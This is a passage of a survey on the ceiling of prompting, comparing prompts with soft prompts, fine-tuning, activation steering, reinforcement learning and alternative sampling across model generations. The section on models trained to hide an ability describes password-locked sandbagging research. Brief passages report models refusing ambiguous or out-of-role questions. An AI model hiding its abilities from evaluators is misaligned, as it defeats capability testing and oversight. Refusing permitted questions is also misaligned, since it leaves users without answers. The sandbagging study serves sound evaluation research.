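Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set attention aside and ask what an ideally trained model would do. Training text comes from many different tasks, and the model has to work out from the context which one it is facing. The best possible predictor does this by Bayes' rule. It gives each task τ a prior weight, equal to how common it was in training, and updates the weights as it reads. Its prediction is an average over tasks:

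p(next token | x) = Σ_τ P(τ | x) × p(next token | x, τ)

A prompt is evidence that changes P(τ | x), the probability of each task given the context.

Suppose a task has a prior weight of 1/1000, so the odds against it are 999 to 1, and each example in the prompt is four times as probable under this task as under the alternatives. Every example then multiplies the odds in its favour by 4:

| Examples in the prompt | Odds in favour of the task | Probability of the task |
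|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 4 to 999 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 64 to 999 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 999 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 16,384 to 999 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 0.999 |

The first few examples barely raise the probability of the intended task, the next few bring it close to 1, and the rest add almost nothing. A task a thousand times rarer would need only five more examples to reach the same probability. A clear instruction can replace many examples, because the words "translate into French" are far more likely to appear before a French translation than before anything else. If a plain request already gives the intended task a probability of 0.9, five such examples raise it to 0.9999, and no prompt can add more than 0.1. This is one way gains from prompting could shrink as models get better at recognising what users want.

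No prompt can select a task with a prior weight of zero, because its odds are 0 and 0 × 4ⁿ is 0 for any n. Genewein and colleagues call tasks "substantially novel" when they require behaviour unlike that of any task in training.

They also identify a less obvious kind of target that prompts may not reach, a mixture of familiar tasks. In tests with coin flips, they trained small networks on sequences from coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, then looked for a prefix of six inputs that would make a network predict a new target as well as possible. For one coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt achieved this, but none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor puts the chance of another head at (h + 1) / (n + 2), which is 12.5% after six flips without a head and 25% after six flips with one. Eight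 flips with one head give exactly 20%, but another head would raise the estimate to 27%. A text prompt needs many more flips to keep the estimate close to 20%.

The second target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. No prefix produced the best possible predictions, and neither did a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but changing all of the network's weights did. A prefix of mostly tails suggests the 20% coin, one of mostly heads suggests the 80% coin, and an even mixture suggests a coin that lands heads half the time instead of leaving both possibilities open.

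The small networks couldn't read a sentence saying that the coin is one of two, but a language model can, so this failure may not carry over to language models. Genewein and colleagues analyse the extreme case, an idealised predictor that gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate. A prompt could bring its predictions close to those of any such process, but the prompt might have to be very long, and whether a short one would be enough is an open problem. They also acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new to a large model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training covered. Real models may also depart from Bayes' rule, because their training and capacity are limited.

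In the experiments, a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the best possible predictions on coin flips, as Hsu and Lai's theorem would suggest, but the predictions worsened rapidly beyond 50 flips, the length used to tune the prompt. Genewein and colleagues suggest that soft prompts exploit the network's internal workings in ways that text can't. A soft prompt's success is therefore weak evidence that a person could write a text prompt with the same effect.

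### Selecting an ability and supplying information

A prompt can improve an answer by selecting an ability the model already has or by supplying information it lacks. The examples in the Bayesian calculation select an ability, because the model could already do the task and the examples make it more likely to do that task rather than another. A prompt that includes a shop's refund policy supplies a fact that the model could not have given, however the question was worded.

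The zero-prior rule applies to tasks, so a prompt can still supply new facts. Training includes the task of answering from a document in the context, and the refund policy is an input to that task. Likewise, Γ can compute functions that nobody had in mind when designing it, because its one ability is to run the program in the prompt. How much a prompt can supply therefore depends on what the model can do with the material. For example, a chess manual in the prompt can give a model the rules and standard openings, but not the ability to calculate ten moves ahead.

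The amount of information in a prompt helps to show whether it selected an ability the model already had or taught it something new. A short phrase can pick out one of 1,000 equally likely tasks, since that takes only about ten yes-or-no choices. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so when it helped an older model solve word problems, the arithmetic must have come from the model. Long prompts are harder to interpret because worked examples can both show which task to do and supply a step the model didn't know. Giving the examples wrong answers, as Min and colleagues did, can help separate these effects.

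| Addition to the prompt | How it helps | When it is likely to stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| A request to reason in steps | Selects an ability | The model reasons in steps by default |
| Examples that show only the form of the answer | Selects an ability | A plain request makes the form clear |
| Worked examples of an unfamiliar method | Selects and supplies | The model knows the method and recognises when to use it |
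| A private document or recent fact | Supplies information | The harness fetches it automatically |
| A complete algorithm | Supplies information | The model knows or can devise an equally good one |

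## What training or editing a model brings out that prompting does not

When a model fails a task with every prompt people have tried, either it lacks the ability or nobody has found the right prompt. Methods that act on the model itself, such as fine-tuning and activation steering, can help tell these cases apart. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes inside its layers as it runs. If a small amount of fine-tuning raises the score a lot, the model probably already had most of the ability.

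### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers usually don't know the most a model can do, so in 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities on purpose. They trained models of about seven billion parameters, now obsolete, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what such a "locked" model can do, so researchers can measure how much of that ability another method recovers without the password.

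The password is part of the prompt, so some prompt does bring out the full ability, though it could be hopeless to guess. Fine-tuning recovered the ability without finding the password. On programming, competition mathematics and explaining faults in code, training on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU it took a few hundred answers, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information about how the model should behave.

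Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on other kinds too, even when each had its own password. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked models outperformed that model but still fell short of their full ability. Testers would have the same difficulty measuring an ability that exceeds human skill, because no person could write good enough examples.

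Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code faults. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model, because that model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

A deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that has never come up. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model may contain a simple rule about the password, while an ordinary model's performance can depend on its context in more complicated ways. They also trained their models to do the tasks well before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small-scale test, networks that learned the password rule during their initial training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned it afterwards,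 but they still needed few.

An ability that prompts haven't brought out may not exist as a finished skill. A model might know the rules of a rare programming language and be good at planning programs, but never have combined the two. The ease of unlocking abilities in these experiments is therefore probably a best case. The experiments also don't measure how far good prompting falls short of fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models poorly suited to testing prompts, because they made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts.

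### Soft prompts that software learns from examples

A soft prompt consists of numbers, so software can learn it from labelled examples by backpropagation. This standard method of training neural networks calculates how a small change to each number would affect the error. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, describes soft prompts as turning the search for the best prompt from a discrete problem into a continuous one.

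Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested soft prompts on T5, a now obsolete family of Google models. Soft prompts became more competitive with full fine-tuning as the models grew, and matched it once the models had billions of parameters. According to "Scaling Down to Scale Up", the models ranged from 10 million to 11 billion parameters, and soft prompts caught up only at around 10 billion. At that size, a soft prompt of 5 vectors did as well as one of 150 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests.

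For those tasks, the right input was enough, without any change to the largest model's weights. But that input may have no equivalent in words. One of the smaller T5 models stopped improving once the soft prompt reached 20 vectors, which contain about 20,000 adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 320,000 bits, whereas 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 332 bits. A soft prompt therefore has room to store a good deal of what can be learned from the labelled examples, unlike a sentence of the same length. Lester and colleagues also report that soft prompts beat GPT-3's few-shot prompting by a large margin, but they were comparing two different models, so we can't tell how much of the margin came from the change of prompt.

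### Editing a model's activations

Prompting has compared much better with other methods when the aim was to steer behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and with 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

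Score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

It is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer that talks only about the bridge and ignores the instruction earns nothing.

Most of the methods edit activations, the numbers inside the model's layers. The simplest of these averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the resulting vector w to each activation h while the model writes:

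new h = h + α × w

The factor α sets the strength of the edit, and a larger α makes the answers less relevant to the instruction. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate source of such vectors, are separate networks that break activations down into thousands of features, which researchers label with the concepts they seem to represent.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
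| Text prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Trained edits to activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trained edit along one direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The prompts performed this well even though Wu and colleagues used them just as a language model wrote them, whereas for most of the editing methods they chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept. But fine-tuning had only 72 example answers per concept to learn from, and more might have helped. Prompting was clearly ahead only on the larger model, possibly because that model is better at following instructions.

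Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say the comparison can seem unfair to the other methods, since developers had trained these models to follow instructions. They also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to match features to concepts, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score but not to prompting's.

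Other methods from 2026 have caught up with prompting on some tests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that editing a model's activations to mimic the effect of a prompt beats prompting in two of AxBench's four settings, one for each model. In other tests, combining activation edits with a prompt made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, though some models wrote less coherently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) finds that prompting still does best on AxBench, but that its own editing method does better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models tested.

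The choice of test therefore affects which method scores best. AxBench took its concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises these concepts as often too fine-grained, and AxBench's instructions as not designed to test particular concepts. AxBench is also a weak test of capability, because any of these models can mention a bridge when asked. It measures how reliably and gracefully a method selects something the model can already do.

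### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already write.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then

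pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training had taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both have hundreds of attempts.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, before and after reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition problems. Omni-MATH here means 821 similar problems that weren't in the training set, and MATH500 is a sample from the MATH test.

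| Model | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled the model's score on a single attempt but hardly changed its score when it had 256 attempts, and longer training lowered that second score. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 at least once. The version with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning does not go beyond what their base models could already do. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, cite two other groups that found that base models overtook trained ones given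 enough attempts.

The evidence that training shrinks the range of solvable problems is less consistent. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. With 256 attempts per problem, models trained with all six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, and three of the six did so on Omni-MATH. The clearest decline came after 450 training steps of 128 problems each, by which point the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Training on a larger and more varied set might not have caused this decline.

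Many attempts also allow lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for most of them. This check isn't entirely secure, because one of the two AIME solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning uses the right method but contains two addition errors, 1,924 for 2,024 and 805 for 905, which cancel out. The results were similar on programming problems, which are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

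By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, a method called distillation, did much better than its base model however many attempts both had. Fine-tuning can therefore add abilities, and the dispute is about whether reinforcement learning does.

### Getting similar results from the base model

Karan and Du asked whether a different way of sampling could get the same performance out of a base model without training. They draw a whole solution y with probability proportional to p(y | x)⁴ rather than with its usual probability p(y | x). This strongly favours solutions that are already likely under the model.

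This differs from lowering the temperature setting, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first beginning has only one continuation, giving a solution with a probability of 40%. The second has two continuations, giving two solutions with a probability of 30% each. Ordinary sampling picks the first beginning 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the same factor reduces that to 16%, because 0.4⁴ is much less than 0.6⁴. Karan and Du's method raises it to 61%, because it sharpens the choice among whole solutions, and 0.4⁴ is more than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴.

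Nobody can list all possible solutions, so the method approximates this by revision. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable the model finds it. It uses no answer key, but on MATH500 it generated almost nine times as many tokens as normal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with one final answer per problem:

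| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, a lower temperature alone recovered more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning, and Karan and Du's method recovered 86% of it. This supports the view that the models already had much of the ability before reinforcement learning. However, all three models were small, and one was instruction-tuned rather than a base model. Reinforcement learning lowered that model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so it was easy for Karan and Du's method to do better on programming. Other researchers have since developed the sampling method further, for example in *Sample Where You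 Struggle* (2026).

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means ordering problems by difficulty. Yue and colleagues had limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger training runs, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

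The difference between adding an ability and bringing one out is partly a matter of degree. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so in principle it could write any solution. If a base model solved a problem once in a million attempts, 1,024 attempts would find the solution only about 0.1% of the time. Training that raised the success rate to 10% would, in practice, have added a new ability. Yue and colleagues ran tests that could detect such changes and found very few in the models they studied.

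### What this implies for the ceiling of prompting

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely, base models have a large elicitation gap. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 before reinforcement learning and 76.3% after it, so the base model's ceiling would have been at least as high as the second score. Ordinary prompting might have closed part of that gap. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison even. In Karan and Du's experiments, the same base model scored 49.8% on MATH500. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, finds that the choice of examples can change reasoning scores substantially, and that examples with longer reasoning generally help on MATH500. On harder problems, the model's developers leave examples out because examples can restrict how long the model reasons.

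Even so, a prompt may not be able to do what the training does. A prompt can ask for long reasoning or a final check because texts with those features look different from texts without them. But right and wrong solutions often look alike, and an instruction to be correct gives the model no new way to tell them apart. In reinforcement learning, an answer key shows which solutions are right, over thousands of attempts. Karan and Du's method relies on the model's own probabilities instead. Those probabilities were evidently more informative in these models than in PaLM, where weighting votes by probability had brought no gain.

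If reinforcement learning does add abilities, the gap between the trained model's score and the base model's overstates how much of the base model's ability prompting failed to bring out. The trained model would then have more abilities for prompts to bring out, as a model does after distillation.

Most people now prompt models that have already had reinforcement learning. If this training also makes some rare solutions rarer, as the longer runs suggest, prompting these models starts from a higher score but may solve fewer problems over many attempts than prompting the base model would. In the AIME test, the trained model did not solve four problems that the base model had solved at least once.

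## Whether the same techniques help less on newer models

If developers train useful prompting techniques into their models, those techniques should help each new generation less, even on tasks that the newest models often get wrong. A good test would apply the same technique to at least two generations, with the same scoring and the same tasks, which would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Few studies do all of this. Most compare models from 2024 or earlier, which are now obsolete, and the evidence about 2026 models comes mainly from the companies that make them.

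### Medical exams and an early reasoning model

Medprompt, a prompting method tested on GPT-4, has three parts. For each question, a program finds similar solved questions and puts them into the prompt. The solutions include reasoning that GPT-4 wrote, which leads the model to reason before it answers. The model then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, a 47% reduction in errors.

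Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It scored 96.0% with no examples or special technique. This shows how much better the new model was, but to find out how much prompting could add, they also had to try the techniques on o1-preview itself.

Only some parts of Medprompt still helped with o1-preview. Including five solved questions in the prompt significantly lowered its score on MedQA, and across all the medical tests, examples usually made no difference or lowered the score. A more detailed task description helped slightly. Majority voting, which mainly adds test-time compute, raised the score on every test.

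Wording could still change how long the model reasoned. Nori and colleagues wrote one prompt that described an emergency and asked for an answer as quickly as possible. Another told the model to take all the time it needed and said the user would be very sad about a hasty mistake. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens.

MedQA left little room for gains. A score of 96% means about 51 wrong answers, and some of the test's questions have incorrect answer keys or lack necessary information. On 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, the model got only about five wrong. High starting scores can hide a gain, but they don't explain why examples made results worse. Voting also helped on MedMCQA, another medical test, where o1-preview started from 83.9%.

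The same study has approximate figures for GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4 but isn't a reasoning model. It scored about 88% on MedQA with ordinary examples and about 92% with Medprompt, at roughly ten times the cost. Medprompt still removed about a third of GPT-4o's errors, but this was less than the nearly half it removed for GPT-4.

### Programming tasks

In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested published methods for programming tasks on GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model. Many of the methods had been developed on GPT-3.5. One of the tests was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

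In Self-collaboration, the same model plays an analyst, a coder and a tester. AgentCoder adds a program that runs tests the model wrote and returns the failures for the model to fix. LDB runs the code one block at a time and shows the model the intermediate values. The table gives the average scores over three runs and the share of the plain prompt's errors that each method removed.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Errors removed, GPT-4o | Errors removed, o1-mini |
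|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90.4% | 93.9% | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 91.5% | 94.1% | 11% | 3% |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9% | 95.7% | 5% | 30% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 96.3% | 43% | 39% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% | 61% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the techniques help less than earlier studies reported for older models, and that reasoning models benefit least. HumanEval is too easy to establish this, because with the plain prompt GPT-4o failed only about 16 problems and o1-mini about 10. A single problem could therefore change the share of errors removed by 6 to 10 percentage points. LDB removed about the same share of errors for both models, and Self-collaboration removed a larger share for o1-mini, the reasoning model.

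In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers kept each method's initial prompts but removed the test results and the rounds of repair. GPT-4o's score with AgentCoder fell from 96.3% to 87.8%, below its score with the plain prompt, and o1-mini's fell from 95.1% to 89.6%. The other methods scored close to the plain prompt. The gains therefore came from running the programs and reporting what went wrong, which a harness does, and the assigned roles and elaborate instructions added little.

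Adding one example helped both models much more when they translated programs from Python to Java. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% with the plain prompt to 77.6%, and o1-mini's rose from 8.5% to 80.3%. The test expected a single function, but the models often wrote a full Java class around it. The example showed the required form, which the plain prompt had left out. A fair baseline prompt would have stated it, so most of this gain is probably due to a poor baseline. For translation from Java to Python, an example changed either model's score by about one point at most.

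The two models differed most clearly in summarising code. Each wrote short comments for 250 Java and 250 Python functions, and a language model rated the comments from 1 to 5. All five prompting techniques raised GPT-4o's average rating in both languages and lowered o1-mini's. Asking the model to find and correct faults in its own comment raised GPT-4o's rating for Python from 3.71 to 4.46, but lowered o1-mini's from 4.12 to 3.71.

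Neither model scored at the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect can't explain these results. However, o1-mini tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o, which may be a disadvantage when the task calls for one short sentence. OpenAI released both models in 2024, so the experiment shows a difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one, which may not hold between successive reasoning models.

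### Rules that stopped helping

In October 2025, Imran Khan, an independent researcher, reported what he calls a "prompting inversion" in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. He compared three prompts on the school-level word problems in GSM8K. One contained only the question, and another added an instruction to think step by step. The third, which he named Sculpting, combined a request for step-by-step work with strict rules requiring the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

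| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

Khan argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from making unnecessary assumptions. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. With 16 invitations, that makes 12 bags. Without the rules, GPT-4o reduced the number a second time, to 9. GPT-5 apparently didn't need the rules to avoid such mistakes, and they sometimes made it too literal. When a problem mentioned selling more lemonade "at the same price", it treated the phrase as ambiguous and refused to answer.

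The evidence for an inversion is weak. On GPT-4o, the prompt with rules solved only four more problems out of 100 than the step-by-step prompt. Even if the results differed on only those four problems, a 4–0 split in either direction would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. On GPT-5, the prompt with rules scored the same as the question alone, so it no longer helped but did no harm. It scored lower only than the step-by-step prompt.

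In Khan's figures, step-by-step prompting removed 36% of GPT-4o mini's errors, 42% of GPT-4o's and, on the full test, 39% of GPT-5's. The gain in points shrank because GPT-5 made fewer errors without it, so these figures also don't show that the technique was becoming less effective.

Khan's data are also open to doubt. He ran each prompt only once per problem. The identifier he gives for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released a model of that name, so it is unclear which model he tested. In one of his examples of GPT-5's mistakes, the model's working reaches 15, but Khan records its answer as 12.

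### Expert personas

The Wharton researchers' fourth report on prompting tested personas on questions hard enough to leave room for improvement. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, they gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law. Meincke told the magazine that a model may answer a hard question correctly only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts.

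Expert personas did not consistently improve results, even when they matched the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions. Asking models to respond like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Some models given an expert role in the wrong field declined to answer because the role lacked the expertise, in some cases more than 10 times out of 25.

These results show that personas, a popular technique, add little on difficult questions, but they don't show that personas help less than they used to. The earlier study of 162 personas, which tested older models, also found no improvement in factual accuracy, so personas may never have made factual answers more accurate.

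### Three pairs of model versions

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) is the most direct test of how techniques fare across versions. It compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and Mistral-7B with Mistral Large. None of these is a reasoning model, and all of them predate 2025.

The researchers took 218 Python programming tasks from an existing dataset by Khojah and colleagues, whose tasks come from open-source projects. They tested five prompts for each task. The first three also came from the dataset, and the researchers created the other two:

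- The plain prompt described the task.
- The few-shot prompt added two examples of inputs and outputs.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a careful step-by-step explanation.
- The contrastive prompt added correct worked examples and incorrect ones, which the researchers made by shuffling names and numbers in the correct explanations.
- The last prompt asked the model to express its reasoning as code.

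The researchers ran every prompt three times on six models, producing 19,620 outputs. They dropped 23 tasks because at least one output for each had no usable code or a similar fault, then scored the remaining 17,550 outputs, from 195 tasks. The table, based on the study's counts of solved tasks, shows the average share of tasks solved with the plain prompt and how many percentage points each technique added or subtracted.

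| Model | Plain prompt | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9% | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7% | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

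Rudyk and colleagues conclude that whether prompting techniques help less on newer models depends on the model family. They report that gains shrink in newer GPT models, continue in Qwen models and follow a mixed pattern in Mistral models.

The counts only partly support this. The gain from ordinary examples fell from 4.3 points on GPT-3.5 to 1.2 on GPT-4o, but the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5. With the best of the four techniques for each model, the gain was almost the same, at 4.3 points on GPT-3.5 and 3.9 on GPT-4o.

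In the Qwen pair, the techniques produced gains only in the newer model. Three of the four lowered Qwen2's score, whereas two of them raised Qwen2.5's. In the Mistral pair, asking for steps helped the older model, Mistral-7B, and hurt the newer one, Mistral Large. But Mistral Large is also much bigger, with about 123 billion parameters to Mistral-7B's 7 billion, so the difference could come from size, training or both. In the original chain-of-thought experiments, by contrast, the larger models benefited and the smaller ones didn't.

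Most of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Suppose changing the prompt alters the result on 20 of the 195 tasks, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The net change would typically be about √20 ≈ 4.5 tasks, or 2.3 percentage points. Only two of the 24 effects in the table are more than twice that size, and both are on Mistral Large. Running each prompt three times doesn't solve this, because the runs reuse the same tasks.

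The study partly repeats Khojah and colleagues' experiment. On the same 195 tasks, few-shot prompting added 3.9 points to GPT-4o's score in the original experiment but 1.2 in the repetition. These two gains for the same model differ by almost as much as the gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the table. GPT-4o's scores were also 6.5 points lower on average in the repetition.

Success rates are around 40%, but rewording the prompt may not fix some of the failures. In many of the tasks, the function depends on other code in the same project. Giving GPT-4o three attempts instead of one raised its overall success rate only from 43.4% to 44.5%, so its failures were rarely due to chance. In the original study, telling models the function's expected arguments reliably helped. This gave them information they needed, which a request to think carefully does not.

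### Deleting most of a system prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes a system prompt with every request, so the instructions have to suit tasks that their writers can't foresee. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of this prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

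Older models still get the full text, as Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, learned from Cat Wu, who works on the product. These are some of the changes that she and her colleague Thariq Shihipar have described:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line | Match the commenting, naming and style of the surrounding code |
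| Always verify changes to what users see on screen | Run the application after larger changes to what users experience |
| Examples of how to use a tool | Options with informative names, such as "pending" and "completed" for items on a to-do list |
| Detailed instructions for code review in every request | Separate instructions that the model loads when it needs them |
| Instructions for a tool in both the system prompt and the tool's description | Instructions in the tool's description only |

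The old rule against comments existed because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. A near-total ban did more good than harm, even though complicated code sometimes needs a longer explanation. According to Anthropic, the newer models can judge this for themselves. The bans had also begun to conflict with other instructions, so a single request could contain instructions both to leave suitable documentation and not to add comments. Wu told Willison that some instructions were correct about 90% of the time, but the model received them every time. Shihipar added that removing examples helped because the model's own ideas were more varied than the examples.

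One would expect this if training had already taught the model to do what the old instructions required. But the company reports no scores and doesn't say how large a loss would have to be for its tests to detect it. Wu said the team runs many tests to catch declines but doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given change to the system prompt improves the output. The deletion shows that most of the old text had become unnecessary on those tests, but different text might still improve the results.

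The 80% figure also overstates how much guidance disappeared, because Anthropic moved some instructions, such as those for code review, to places where the model can still read them. These instructions may still be useful when a task calls for them.

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, similarly recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of programming agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%. The quoted passage doesn't specify how long or repetitive the original prompts were, so part of the improvement may be because they were poorly written.

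If OpenAI's figures are right, they are evidence that prompts still matter. Changing only the system prompt made a noticeable difference to a 2026 model's results. The shorter prompt worked better, so someone who kept using an old, detailed prompt would lose performance.

Developers' guides have been moving in this direction since the first reasoning models. In 2024, OpenAI advised users of o1 not to ask for a chain of thought and warned that too much retrieved material could make answers worse. But the guides don't always agree with independent tests. Knowledge at Wharton notes that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still encourages users to assign the model a role, which brought no consistent gain on hard questions.

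### When better models reward better prompts

A prompt can still make a large difference when a plain request leaves a model far below its best. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The boards ranged from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. A structured prompt, designed to make the models attend to the puzzle's constraints, raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0% and took 1.56 times as long to run.

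Xu and colleagues report that smaller models benefited more, with a relative gain of 244.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 66.8% for one with 120 billion. Relative gains can mislead because they depend so much on the starting score. Suppose the small model improved from 25% to 86% and the large one from 57% to 95%. These invented scores would give almost exactly the reported relative gains, but the prompt would have removed 81% of the small model's errors and 88% of the large one's. The experiment also compared models of different sizes, not different generations. It does show that some models could do much better on this puzzle than they did with a plain prompt.

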